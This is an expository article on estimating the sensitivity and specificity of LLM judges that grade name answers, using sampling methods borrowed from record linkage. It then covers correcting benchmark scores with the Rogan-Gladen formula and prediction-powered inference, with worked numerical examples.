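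Even careful reviewers mislabel some answers. Suppose a judge and a reviewer each make mistakes on 3% of answers, independently. They will disagree on nearly 6%, so an evaluator who treats the reviewer as always right will estimate the judge's error rate at about twice its true value. If they tend to make mistakes on the same answers, the estimate will be lower and may fall below the true rate.

Imperfect labels can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that existing validation methods could select a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one alternative methods chose. It studied ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity, on which people can reasonably disagree. Names usually leave less room for opinion, but people can also reasonably disagree about whether "Rufus" and "Rufus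 and Chaka Khan" name the same thing.

Observers of the census rehearsal recommended some inexpensive improvements. Matchers would have a list of common questions and answers, updated daily, an open call for discussing difficult cases, a refresher on the rules before work began, and a break every 90 minutes in the morning and every hour in the afternoon. For grading, two people should decide independently before any discussion, and the evaluator should keep both original grades. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell how often the reviewers disagreed.

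## Estimating the grader's error rates from hand-checked cases

An evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong by comparing its grades with those people gave to a sample of the same answers. Statisticians have long had a similar problem estimating error rates in linked records. In *Quality assessment in data linkage*, Doidge, Christen and Harron warn that every available method either finds only some of the errors or only estimates how common they are.

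### Random samples and rare errors

The simplest method is to check a random sample of all the graded answers. If reviewers find *k* errors in *n* answers, the estimated error rate is *k*/*n*. This requires no assumptions about the grader, but it reveals little when errors are rare.

If a grader's true error rate is *p*, the chance that reviewers find no errors in 100 of the grader's grades is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. More generally, *n* checks without an error rule out rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 checks without an error to show that a rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

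The sample also needs enough correct answers to estimate how often the judge misses a match, and enough wrong answers to estimate how often it accepts a false one. If a model gets 5% of questions right, 200 of its answers will include about ten correct ones. If the judge accepts nine of those ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

When several models have answered the same questions, reviewers can save time by checking all the answers to one question together. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) recommends a similar approach for databases, in which reviewers draw records at random and check everything that belongs with each one. But the grader tends to make the same errors on answers to one question, so checking them provides less information than checking the same number of answers to different questions. The formula for judges with overlapping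 errors applies here too. If reviewers check ten answers to each of 60 questions and the correlation between errors on the same question is 0.3, the 600 checks provide about as much information as 600 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 162 independent ones.

### Checking more answers where errors are likely

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, or strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. An evaluator can form the strata by the judge's verdict, a match score, the script of the answer or the origin of the name, and then check more answers in the strata where errors are likely. If stratum *s* contains *Nₛ* answers and its sample has an error rate of *pₛ*, the estimated overall error rate is

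*p* = Σ *Nₛ pₛ* / Σ *Nₛ*

In this invented example, reviewers check 600 of 10,000 graded answers:

| Stratum | Answers | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, identical to the gold answer | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, different from the gold answer | 1,500 | 200 | 12 | 90 |
| Rejected, similar spelling or another script | 500 | 150 | 45 | 150 |
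| Rejected, all others | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 60 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **600** | **60** | **300** |

The reviewers found errors in 10% of the answers they checked, but the estimated error rate for the whole test is 3%. The 90 estimated errors among accepted answers are false matches, and the 210 among rejected answers are missed matches. About 6,410 of the 6,500 accepted answers are correct, so the grader's sensitivity is 6,410 / 6,620 = 96.8%, and its specificity is 3,290 / 3,380 = 97.3%.

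The usual formula gives the 3% estimate a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for a simple random sample of 600. However, the formula treats the error rate as known to be zero in the stratum where no errors were found. Finding no errors in 100 checks is still consistent with about 150 false matches among the 5,000 identical answers, more than the estimated total for all the other accepted answers. The sample alone therefore doesn't justify trusting the identical answers, though the evaluator may have other good reasons to do so.

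Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, use a standard formula to decide how many cases to check in each stratum:

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) *N* / [*z*² *p*(1 − *p*) + *w*² (*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the size of the stratum, *p* is a guess at the rate to be estimated, *w* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 1,500 accepted answers that differ from the gold answer, a guess of 6% requires 208 checks for a margin of three percentage points and 587 for a margin of 1.5 points.

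Lam and colleagues took their guesses from a linkage program's match probabilities. They tested the design on 478,307 pairs of historical records whose true status was known, and divided the pairs into ten bands by match probability, from lowest to highest. In the fifth band, the average probability was close to zero, but 27% of the pairs were true matches. In the sixth, the average was 2%, but 71% were true matches. An evaluator who skips answers because a judge is confident about them could similarly miss a large group of errors.

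In the same test, the design's estimate of the overall share of matches was wrong by an average of 9.3 percentage points with 34,263 checks, whereas a simple random sample of that size would typically be wrong by about 0.2. The error was almost the same in all five trials, which suggests a bias, such as a mistake in the weights or strata that nobody sampled. Lam and colleagues instead attribute the larger errors to the middle bands, where matches and non-matches are hard to separate, but that would make the estimates vary from one trial to the next. An evaluator should try out a complicated sampling plan on data with known answers before relying on it.

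Failing to adjust for the sampling can be even more misleading. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) reports an experiment with a matching program whose true precision was 52%. The researchers drew 200 of 10,000 fictional records, added all their true duplicates, and measured precision within that small set. More than half the time, the result was 100%, probably because most of the false links led to records outside the set. A properly weighted estimate was nearly unbiased. A hand-picked test set of famous names could similarly make an LLM judge look more accurate than it is, by leaving out the people it would confuse with the famous ones.

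### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each case its own probability of being drawn instead of using fixed strata. If uniform sampling would draw a case with probability *p* and the evaluator draws it with probability *q*, the case gets a weight of *p*/*q*. A case that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, developed this method for databases in which matches are extremely rare. Two of their product catalogues had 1,300 matches among 4.4 million possible pairs, so 1,000 random pairs would contain an average of 0.3 matches. Their program, OASIS, works as follows:

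1. Divide the pairs into strata by similarity score, usually 30 to 60 of them.
2. Use the scores to guess the share of true matches in each stratum.
3. Calculate which strata would improve the estimate most, and draw one at random, favouring those strata.
4. Draw a random pair from that stratum and ask a person whether it is a match.
5. Update the guesses and the estimate, and return to step 3.

Let *l* be 1 if the person calls the pair a match and *d* be 1 if the matching program accepted it, with 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the pair's weight. The estimate is

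*F* = Σ *w l d* / [*α* Σ *w d* + (1 − *α*) Σ *w l*]

Setting *α* to 1 gives precision, 0 gives recall and ½ gives F1. To estimate F1 efficiently, OASIS samples rejected pairs in proportion to the square root of their estimated chance of being a match. A rejected pair with a 1% chance is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a 0.01% chance. Accepted pairs follow a different formula: if F1 is 0.9, an accepted pair with a 50% chance of being a match is about three times as likely to be drawn as one with a 99% chance.

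OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to reach the same accuracy when non-matches outnumbered matches by more than 3,000 to one. Stratified sampling alone did little better than random sampling in this comparison, because it sampled each stratum in proportion to its size.

On 20,000 tweets divided almost evenly between two classes, OASIS had almost no advantage over random sampling. Evaluations often have a similar balance of right and wrong answers, so a random sample may be good enough for estimating a judge's F1. But the tweet classifier got about 23% of the items wrong. If an LLM judge makes only one false match per 1,000 answers, a random sample will miss most of them. Importance sampling could help, but the evaluator would have to choose sampling probabilities suited to estimating the number of false matches instead of F1. Doidge and colleagues advise against using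 F1 to judge linkage quality.

Importance sampling can give a single label too much influence. OASIS reserves a small share of its draws for uniform sampling, so that every stratum can be sampled. In the experiments this share was 0.1%, which allows weights as high as 1,000. One unexpected match in a rarely sampled stratum can therefore change the estimate sharply, and so can one reviewer's mistake. Marchant and Rubinstein took their labels from an answer key, so their results don't show the effect of reviewers' mistakes. For a test with a few thousand answers, fixed strata are simpler and probably almost as efficient.

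### Estimating false matches from the distribution of scores

Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin wanted to estimate the false-match rate at any threshold without having clerks label each new set of records. They defined the false-match rate as the share of accepted pairs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. Belin had found in *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* that Fellegi and Sunter's method did not produce the rate the user requested. On data from a 1986 test census in Los Angeles, users who requested a rate of 1% got 6%, and those who requested 0.001% got 2.2%. Belin blamed the method's assumption that the fields were independent.

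The method that Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, proposed treats the scores as a mixture of two overlapping distributions, one for true matches and one for false ones:

1. Take labelled pairs from an earlier, similar project. Find a mathematical transformation that makes each group's scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and note how much wider one curve is than the other.
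2. Use expectation-maximisation to fit two such curves to the new, unlabelled scores. This gives the centre of each curve and the share of pairs that belong to it.
3. For any threshold, calculate how much of each curve lies above it.

If *λ* is the share of pairs that are not matches, and *A* and *B* are the shares of non-matches and matches that score above the threshold, then

false-match rate = *λA* / [*λA* + (1 − *λ*)*B*]

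For example, if 10% of the pairs are non-matches and the threshold lets through 5% of the non-matches and 95% of the matches, then non-matches make up 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855) = 0.58% of the pairs let through.

With labelled data from Los Angeles, Belin's early version predicted a false-match rate of 1.39% at one threshold for St Louis, close to the true rate of 1.24%. With labelled data from St Louis, it predicted 2.34% at one threshold for Los Angeles, far above the true rate of 0.35%. The 1995 version did well on census data and, in simulations, overestimated false matches only slightly on average.

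Winkler writes in *Advanced Methods for Record Linkage* that the method needs suitable labelled data, records that can each match only one other record, and two clearly separated curves. The method did not converge when Winkler calculated the match weights in a way that allowed for dependence between fields.

In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) found larger failures at the US Census Bureau. They hid the Social Security numbers in records whose owners were known, ran the Bureau's matching program, and checked whether it identified the same people.

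| Records and search | Predicted false-match rate | Observed false-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, by address | 2.22% | 0.004% |
| Indian Health Service, by name | 0.272% | 0.714% |
| Commercial data, by address | 1.70% | 0.146% |
| Commercial data, by date of birth | 1.67% | 6.604% |

The prediction was more than 500 times too high in one case and four times too low in another. Most records received one of a few match weights, so the scores formed tall spikes instead of smooth curves, and no transformation made them normally distributed.

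An LLM judge's scores would probably have the same problem, because a judge asked for a score from 0 to 100 may give mostly round numbers near the ends. If the judge returns only "correct" or "incorrect", the method has no distribution to fit. The method is better suited to a continuous score, such as the margin between "yes" and "no", and the evaluator should still check the method's predictions against hand-graded answers.

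Winkler (2007), in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, tried to do without labels by treating very high scores as matches and very low ones as non-matches. The estimates of false matches were fairly accurate for two of three pairs of census files and clearly wrong for the third, and Winkler could not explain why. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) estimates errors from the number of links each record has. Similarly, if a question has one right answer and the grader accepts both "Johann Christian Bach" and "Johann Sebastian Bach", at least one of those grades is a false match. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum number of false matches without hand-checking.

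### Finding missed matches

Missed matches are all among the rejected pairs, and in large files they are very hard to find. Two files of 10,000 records each form 100 million pairs. If the program misses 500 matches, only about one rejected pair in 200,000 is a missed match, and a random sample of 1,000 rejected pairs would almost certainly contain none.

Concentrating on similar-looking pairs doesn't fully solve the problem. Winkler gives the example of Susan K. Jones, born on 16 January 1964, who appears in another file as Karen Smith, born on 10 November 1975. She has changed her surname and uses her middle name, and the second birth date is wrong. Most programs would never compare these two records. Winkler concludes that when many records differ this much, nobody can tell without extra information how many matches are missing.

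Grading is much easier, because each candidate answer has only one question and usually one gold answer. The evaluator can draw a random sample from the complete list of rejected answers. If the sample includes "Karen Smith" and the gold answer is "Susan K. Jones", the reviewer sees both names together and can look up whether they belong to the same woman.

The number of hand checks needed depends on the model being tested. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 379 of every 1,000 answers, and 108 of those were missed matches, so a sample of 100 rejections would contain about 28 missed matches. For the hypothetical weak model that got only 5% of questions right, the same judge would reject about 927 of every 1,000 answers, only seven or eight of them correct. A sample of 100 rejections would then contain fewer than one missed match on average.

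Estimating sensitivity from a strong model's answers therefore takes less work. But a judge's accuracy depends partly on which model wrote the answers, so the evaluator should still check some rejections from every model they compare.

### Test pairs with known answers

Record linkage also uses cases whose correct result is known in advance. Doidge and colleagues use the term negative controls for records that should not link to anything, and positive controls for records that should have a match. If a program links a negative control, the link must be false. Hof, van de Wiel and colleagues (2025) create negative controls by adding synthetic records that have no true match. Missed links are harder to estimate this way.

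For a grader, an evaluator can create both kinds of test from a list of questions and gold answers:

| Question | Gold answer | Test answer | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Michio Sugeno | Sugeno Michio | Accept |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | Mary Anne Evans | Accept |
| Who was India's first female prime minister? | Indira Gandhi | इंदिरा गांधी | Accept |
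| Which composer was known as "the London Bach"? | Johann Christian Bach | Johann Sebastian Bach | Reject |
| Which footballer won the 2002 Ballon d'Or? | Ronaldo | Cristiano Ronaldo | Reject |

The grader misses a match when it rejects a variant of a name, and makes a false match when it accepts a namesake. A program can produce hundreds of variants by reordering names, shortening them to initials, adding titles or looking up aliases. Good namesakes take more work, because they should share part of the name and preferably the profession. A person should check the finished pairs, since an error in constructing them can reverse the conclusion, as it did in Huyut's sanctions test.

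These tests are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing prompts. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of reordered names but only 60% of names in another script. On a test with equal numbers of each, its overall sensitivity would be 79.5%. In the real evaluation, its sensitivity would be 98.2% if 2% of the correct answers were in another script and the rest were reordered names, and 91.2% if 20% were in another script. The evaluator can learn the real proportions only from a sample of natural answers.

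Namesakes have the same limitation. A judge that accepts 10% of them probably has a much lower false-match rate on natural wrong answers, because many of those are names that look nothing like the gold answer. How much lower depends on how often the tested model confuses namesakes.

Generated pairs also leave out errors that nobody thought to include. Natural answers can be long and hedged, or contain the right name followed by a false detail. Variants written by a language model may be easier to judge than natural ones, because a judge trained on similar text is likely to recognize the same aliases. Fixed rules may produce unnaturally hard variants, like the automatic transliterations that Gopal and colleagues tried.

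A register that gives each person a permanent number is a good source of more natural variants. *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results* (Lam, Ziyad and colleagues, 2024) used eleven annual copies of a US voter register to find people whose recorded names had changed from one year to the next. The voter number showed that both names belonged to one person. Such pairs include real misspellings and changes of surname, but they show how people and clerks vary names, not how language models do.

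### Differences between groups of names

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The review *Data Linkage* covered fourteen record-linkage studies of ethnic or racial groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities, and five found no difference. In one Australian study, mothers born in Australia had lower linkage rates than other mothers because more of them used private hospitals that did not record full names.

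*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* used records of children in intensive care to test the algorithm that links English hospital records. The algorithm had a false-match rate of 0.2% and missed 4.1% of true matches, and errors were more common for Black, Asian and other minority patients. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* examined about 73,000 babies' records and found that a program had linked 636 to the wrong mother and failed to link 297. Both kinds of error were more common for babies of non-White background, but also for twins and babies born early, and missing data were a major cause.

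In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana. The results section gives sensitivities from 58% to 99% for different racial groups and data sources, although the abstract gives 85% as the lowest. Some groups were very small. One data source had 8,551 pairs for White patients but only 30 for Native Americans, too few for a precise estimate. The racial comparison may also have left out some of the hardest cases, because it excluded pairs if race was missing or differed between the two records.

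These disparities don't apply directly to graders, because many of them come from missing addresses or identity numbers, which a grader never uses. Causes that involve names are more relevant. In *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, 64.7% of the people whom the program failed to link correctly had completely different surnames in the two records. Men were more likely than women to be matched correctly, probably because more women change their surnames at marriage. A grader could also miss more matches for women if the gold answer uses a maiden name and the candidate answer uses a married one.

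False matches can also be more common in some groups. Resnick (2017) points out that two different people who share a first name are also more likely to share a surname, because both names vary by ethnicity. A judge is therefore more likely to encounter two people with the same full name in a community where a few names are very common. A language model may also accept far fewer true matches when names are in a less familiar script, as Gopal and colleagues found with Devanagari.

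A simple random sample is a poor way to detect such differences. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of correct answers with names of English origin and 88% of those with names of Arabic origin. If a tenth of the correct answers have Arabic names and the rest have English ones, overall sensitivity is 97%, which looks good. A random sample of 400 correct answers would contain about 40 Arabic names. Even if the sample showed the true difference of ten percentage points, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the evaluator could not be confident that a difference existed.

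With 200 correct answers from each group, the margin would fall to about five points for the same number of checks. The evaluator should weight the two groups by their real shares when calculating the overall rate, but also report the separate rates. A broad category such as "Arabic origin" could still combine names that have one established English spelling with names that have a dozen, so grouping names by script and number of known spellings may be more useful than grouping them by ethnicity alone.

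## Correcting a reported score for the grader's errors

An evaluator who has estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In grading, an accepted answer corresponds to a positive test, and a correct answer corresponds to a person who has the disease.

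### From the raw score to the true one

Let *θ* be the share of answers that are truly correct and *p* the raw score, which is the share the judge accepts. Let *Se* be the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The accepted answers are of two kinds:

1. Correct answers make up a share *θ* of the total, and the judge accepts *Se* of them.
2. Wrong answers make up 1 − *θ*, and the judge accepts 1 − *Sp* of them.

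By the law of total probability, the raw score is the sum of the two:

*p* = *θ* *Se* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 62% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.62 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.85 = 61.2%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 612 are correct and 388 are wrong. The judge accepts about 581 of the correct answers and 39 of the wrong ones, which gives the 620 it accepted in total.

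The correction is small here because the 31 missed matches nearly cancel the 39 false ones. They cancel exactly when

*θ* = (1 − *Sp*) / [(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *Sp*)]

which is 66.7% for this judge. The raw score is too high for any model below that level and too low for any model above it.

| True score | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | +8.5 |
| 30% | 35.5% | +5.5 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +2.5 |
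| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 86.5% | −3.5 |

In *Beyond Case Law*, the errors of the judge of legal answers cancel out when a model's true accuracy is about 18%, so the judge scores stronger models too low and weaker ones too high.

Raw scores also understate the gap between models. In the table, true scores of 50% and 90% are 40 points apart, but the raw scores are 34 points apart. The raw gap equals the true gap multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 0.85 here. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. When *J* is 0, no formula can recover the true score from the judge's grades.

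The corrected score can also fall below zero. If this judge accepted only 8% of all answers, but was estimated to accept 10% of wrong ones, the formula would give −2.4%. Evaluators normally report zero in that case, but a negative score may mean that specificity was underestimated, which is a particular problem when the outcome being counted is rare.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the evaluator has only estimates from a calibration sample, the answers that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Let *n* be the number of answers graded only by the judge, and let the calibration sample contain *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

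[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

The first term is the test's sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty in the judge's specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by *J*² makes the result much less certain when the judge is poor.

In the example, suppose *n* is 1,000 and the calibration sample has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The corrected score is then 61.2%, with a 95% margin of error of 5.4 points. Grading more answers with the judge could not bring the margin below 4.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary grades of each kind, so that a judge that makes no errors on a small sample isn't treated as perfect. With that adjustment, the interval runs from 55.7% to 67.0%.

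The raw score of 62% would have a margin of only 3.0 points, but that margin ignores the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, grading models at 21 levels of true accuracy. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

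They also worked out how to divide the labelling effort. For a judge with low error rates, the interval is shortest when

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)]

For the judge in the example, 200 labels should cover about 107 correct answers and 93 wrong ones. If the raw score were 90%, the split would be about 173 to 27. Most of the labels go to the more common kind of answer. The formula needs rough error rates, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

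The evaluator doesn't know which answers are correct until somebody has graded them, so they can only aim for this split by using the judge's verdicts to stratify the sample and then weighting the results.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels can give an interval less than ten points wide, but their formula gives about 13 points for their own example. In that example, the judge with a specificity of 0.7 gives a raw score of 30%, which is what it would give a model that got everything wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the 13 points already exclude the half of the interval that falls below zero. At a raw score of 50%, the same judge would need nearly 900 labels to bring the width down to ten points. The better judge in the running example would need about 160, provided it had graded a very large test.

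### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people accepted. In the running example, the margin of error would then be 6.8 points, so using the judge as well narrows it modestly.

With a weaker judge, the corrected score is less precise than a score from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two, assuming the judge can grade unlimited answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise. At 90%, it is more precise for models with true scores between about 17% and 83%.

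None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, was good enough. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons. Comparing an answer with a gold answer is usually easier than predicting votes, so many judges that do this should be good enough, but the French medical judges described earlier would not be.

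### More than two grades

The same method works for graders with more than two grades, such as SimpleQA's, which marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a full confusion matrix and inverts it.

Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers graded on a six-point scale by a judge biased toward the middle grades. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250, the judge's count averaged 312, and the corrected count averaged 265. But the corrected counts varied about five times as much between simulations as the judge's counts, because the 200 labels were spread across six grades. Rare grades may have to be merged before the correction is useful.

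### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the main alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction. It subtracts the human average grade from the judge's average grade in the calibration sample, then subtracts that difference from the raw score. This doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose people accept 126 of 200 randomly chosen answers (63.0%) and the judge accepts 129 of the same answers (64.5%). The judge's acceptance rate is 1.5 points too high. If the judge accepts 62.0% of the other 1,000 answers, the PPI estimate is 62.0 − 1.5 = 60.5%.

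A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human score and adjusts it:

*θ* = human score + *λ* (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the calibration sample)

Here the judge accepted more of the calibration sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more correct answers than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the human score a little. The number *λ* sets how much to rely on the judge. If *λ* is 0, the estimate is the human score alone, and if *λ* is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The best value, with *m* labelled answers and *n* others, is

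*λ* = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × *θ*(1 − *θ*) *J* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In the example, *λ* is 0.71, and the estimate is 63.0 − 0.71 × 2.5 = 61.2%. As *J* approaches 0, so does *λ*, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the estimate from the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead divides by a number close to zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is at least as good as either. Their formulas give these margins for the running example, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other answers:

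| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.4 points |
| PPI | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

The differences are much larger for poor judges. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and gave each method the human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, fewer than 50 in each case. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. For a score between 0 and 100, the Rogan-Gladen intervals are almost uninformative. A judge that checks short factual answers against a gold answer should have a far higher *J*, so the choice of method would matter less.

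PPI and PPI++ need a calibration sample that resembles the test. Suppose the evaluator labelled answers from an old model that was right 80% of the time, and now wants to score a new model that is right 40% of the time. The judge in the running example would accept 78% of the old model's answers and 44% of the new one's. Because the judge's score for the old model is two points too low, PPI would add two points to the new model's score and report 46%. PPI++ would be even further off, because it gives more weight to the old model's labels. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.44 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 40%, the new model's true accuracy.

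Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older formula is that it stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. An evaluator could then label one sample and use it to correct every model's score, instead of labeling a new sample for each model.

### Reusing one calibration sample for several models

This saving can go wrong with names. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. Model A uses the spellings found in English-language newspapers. A quarter of model B's correct answers use unfamiliar romanisations (spellings in Latin letters). The judge accepts 95% of the familiar spellings and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 for model A and 0.85 for model B.

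| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Raw score | 59% | 53% | 6.0 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 53.3% | 6.7 points |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 63.5% | 56.5% | 7.1 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Both shared corrections make the comparison worse than no correction. They divide the gap by *J* to undo the shrinkage that an imperfect judge causes, but here the judge's errors created the whole gap, so dividing by *J* enlarges the error.

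Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of this error. If an evaluator corrects model B's score with error rates measured on model A, the result is off by

[*θ*_B (*Se*_B − *Se*_A) − (1 − *θ*_B)(*Sp*_B − *Sp*_A)] / *J*_A

In the example, that is 0.6 × (−0.10) / 0.90 = −6.7 points. PPI++ does not avoid the problem. Fiedler showed that for PPI++ to be right on average when using another model's labels, *λ* must equal 1/*J*, which makes the formula identical to Rogan-Gladen.

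Fiedler also found the failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges received each model's reasoning, without its final answer or the answer key, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. Fiedler could check every correction against the true scores from the answer key. The shared correction used labels from Qwen only. The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

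| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −8.9 (−16 to −3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain lead for Qwen. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, using no more human labels than the shared correction. However, it exaggerated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

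These judges were unusually weak because they had no gold answer. In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A judge comparing names with a *J* of 0.9 would multiply a mismatch by only 1.1. The mismatch would remain, though, and could easily exceed the true difference between two leading models.

Comparisons of raw scores are sometimes right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma a raw score of 72% and Qwen 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. The gap between the raw scores was almost exactly right because both were about 39 points too high.

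### Checking whether sharing is safe

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval was −0.25 to +0.02, and the shared correction still failed.

The sensitivities alone showed the problem more clearly in that case. Mistral Large accepted 88.7% of Gemma's correct answers and 94.7% of Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference in *J* was less certain because *J* also depends on specificity, which Fiedler had to estimate from a smaller number of wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as comparing *J*, particularly with names, where unfamiliar spellings mainly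 affect sensitivity.

Even that comparison needs many labels. If the evaluator checked 100 answers from each of the two models in the romanisation example, they would fail to detect the true ten-point difference about half the time.

Another approach, from Lee and colleagues, is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of answer, correct the score within each kind, and combine the results. For names, the evaluator could separate familiar spellings from unfamiliar ones. In the example, the judge's error rates for each kind of spelling are the same whichever model wrote the answer, so one calibration sample covering both kinds would give both models a corrected score of 60%. The method fails if the models differ in another way that affects the judge, such as the length of their answers.

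PPI++ is the better default for comparing models when evaluators can afford separate labels. Fiedler also advises evaluators to state whether the models shared a calibration sample, keep both models' answers to the same question together when calculating the interval, and make a weaker claim if *J* is low.

### A corrected count of matching review comments

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a large matching problem in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They used human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals to study how often two reviewers make the same criticism of a paper, and whether AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do.

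Two comments counted as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. There were 65,704 pairs of comments to compare, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge. On 164 pairs labelled by hand, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). The correction is therefore

true rate = (raw rate − 0.032) / 0.84

| Pairs of comments from | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
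|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

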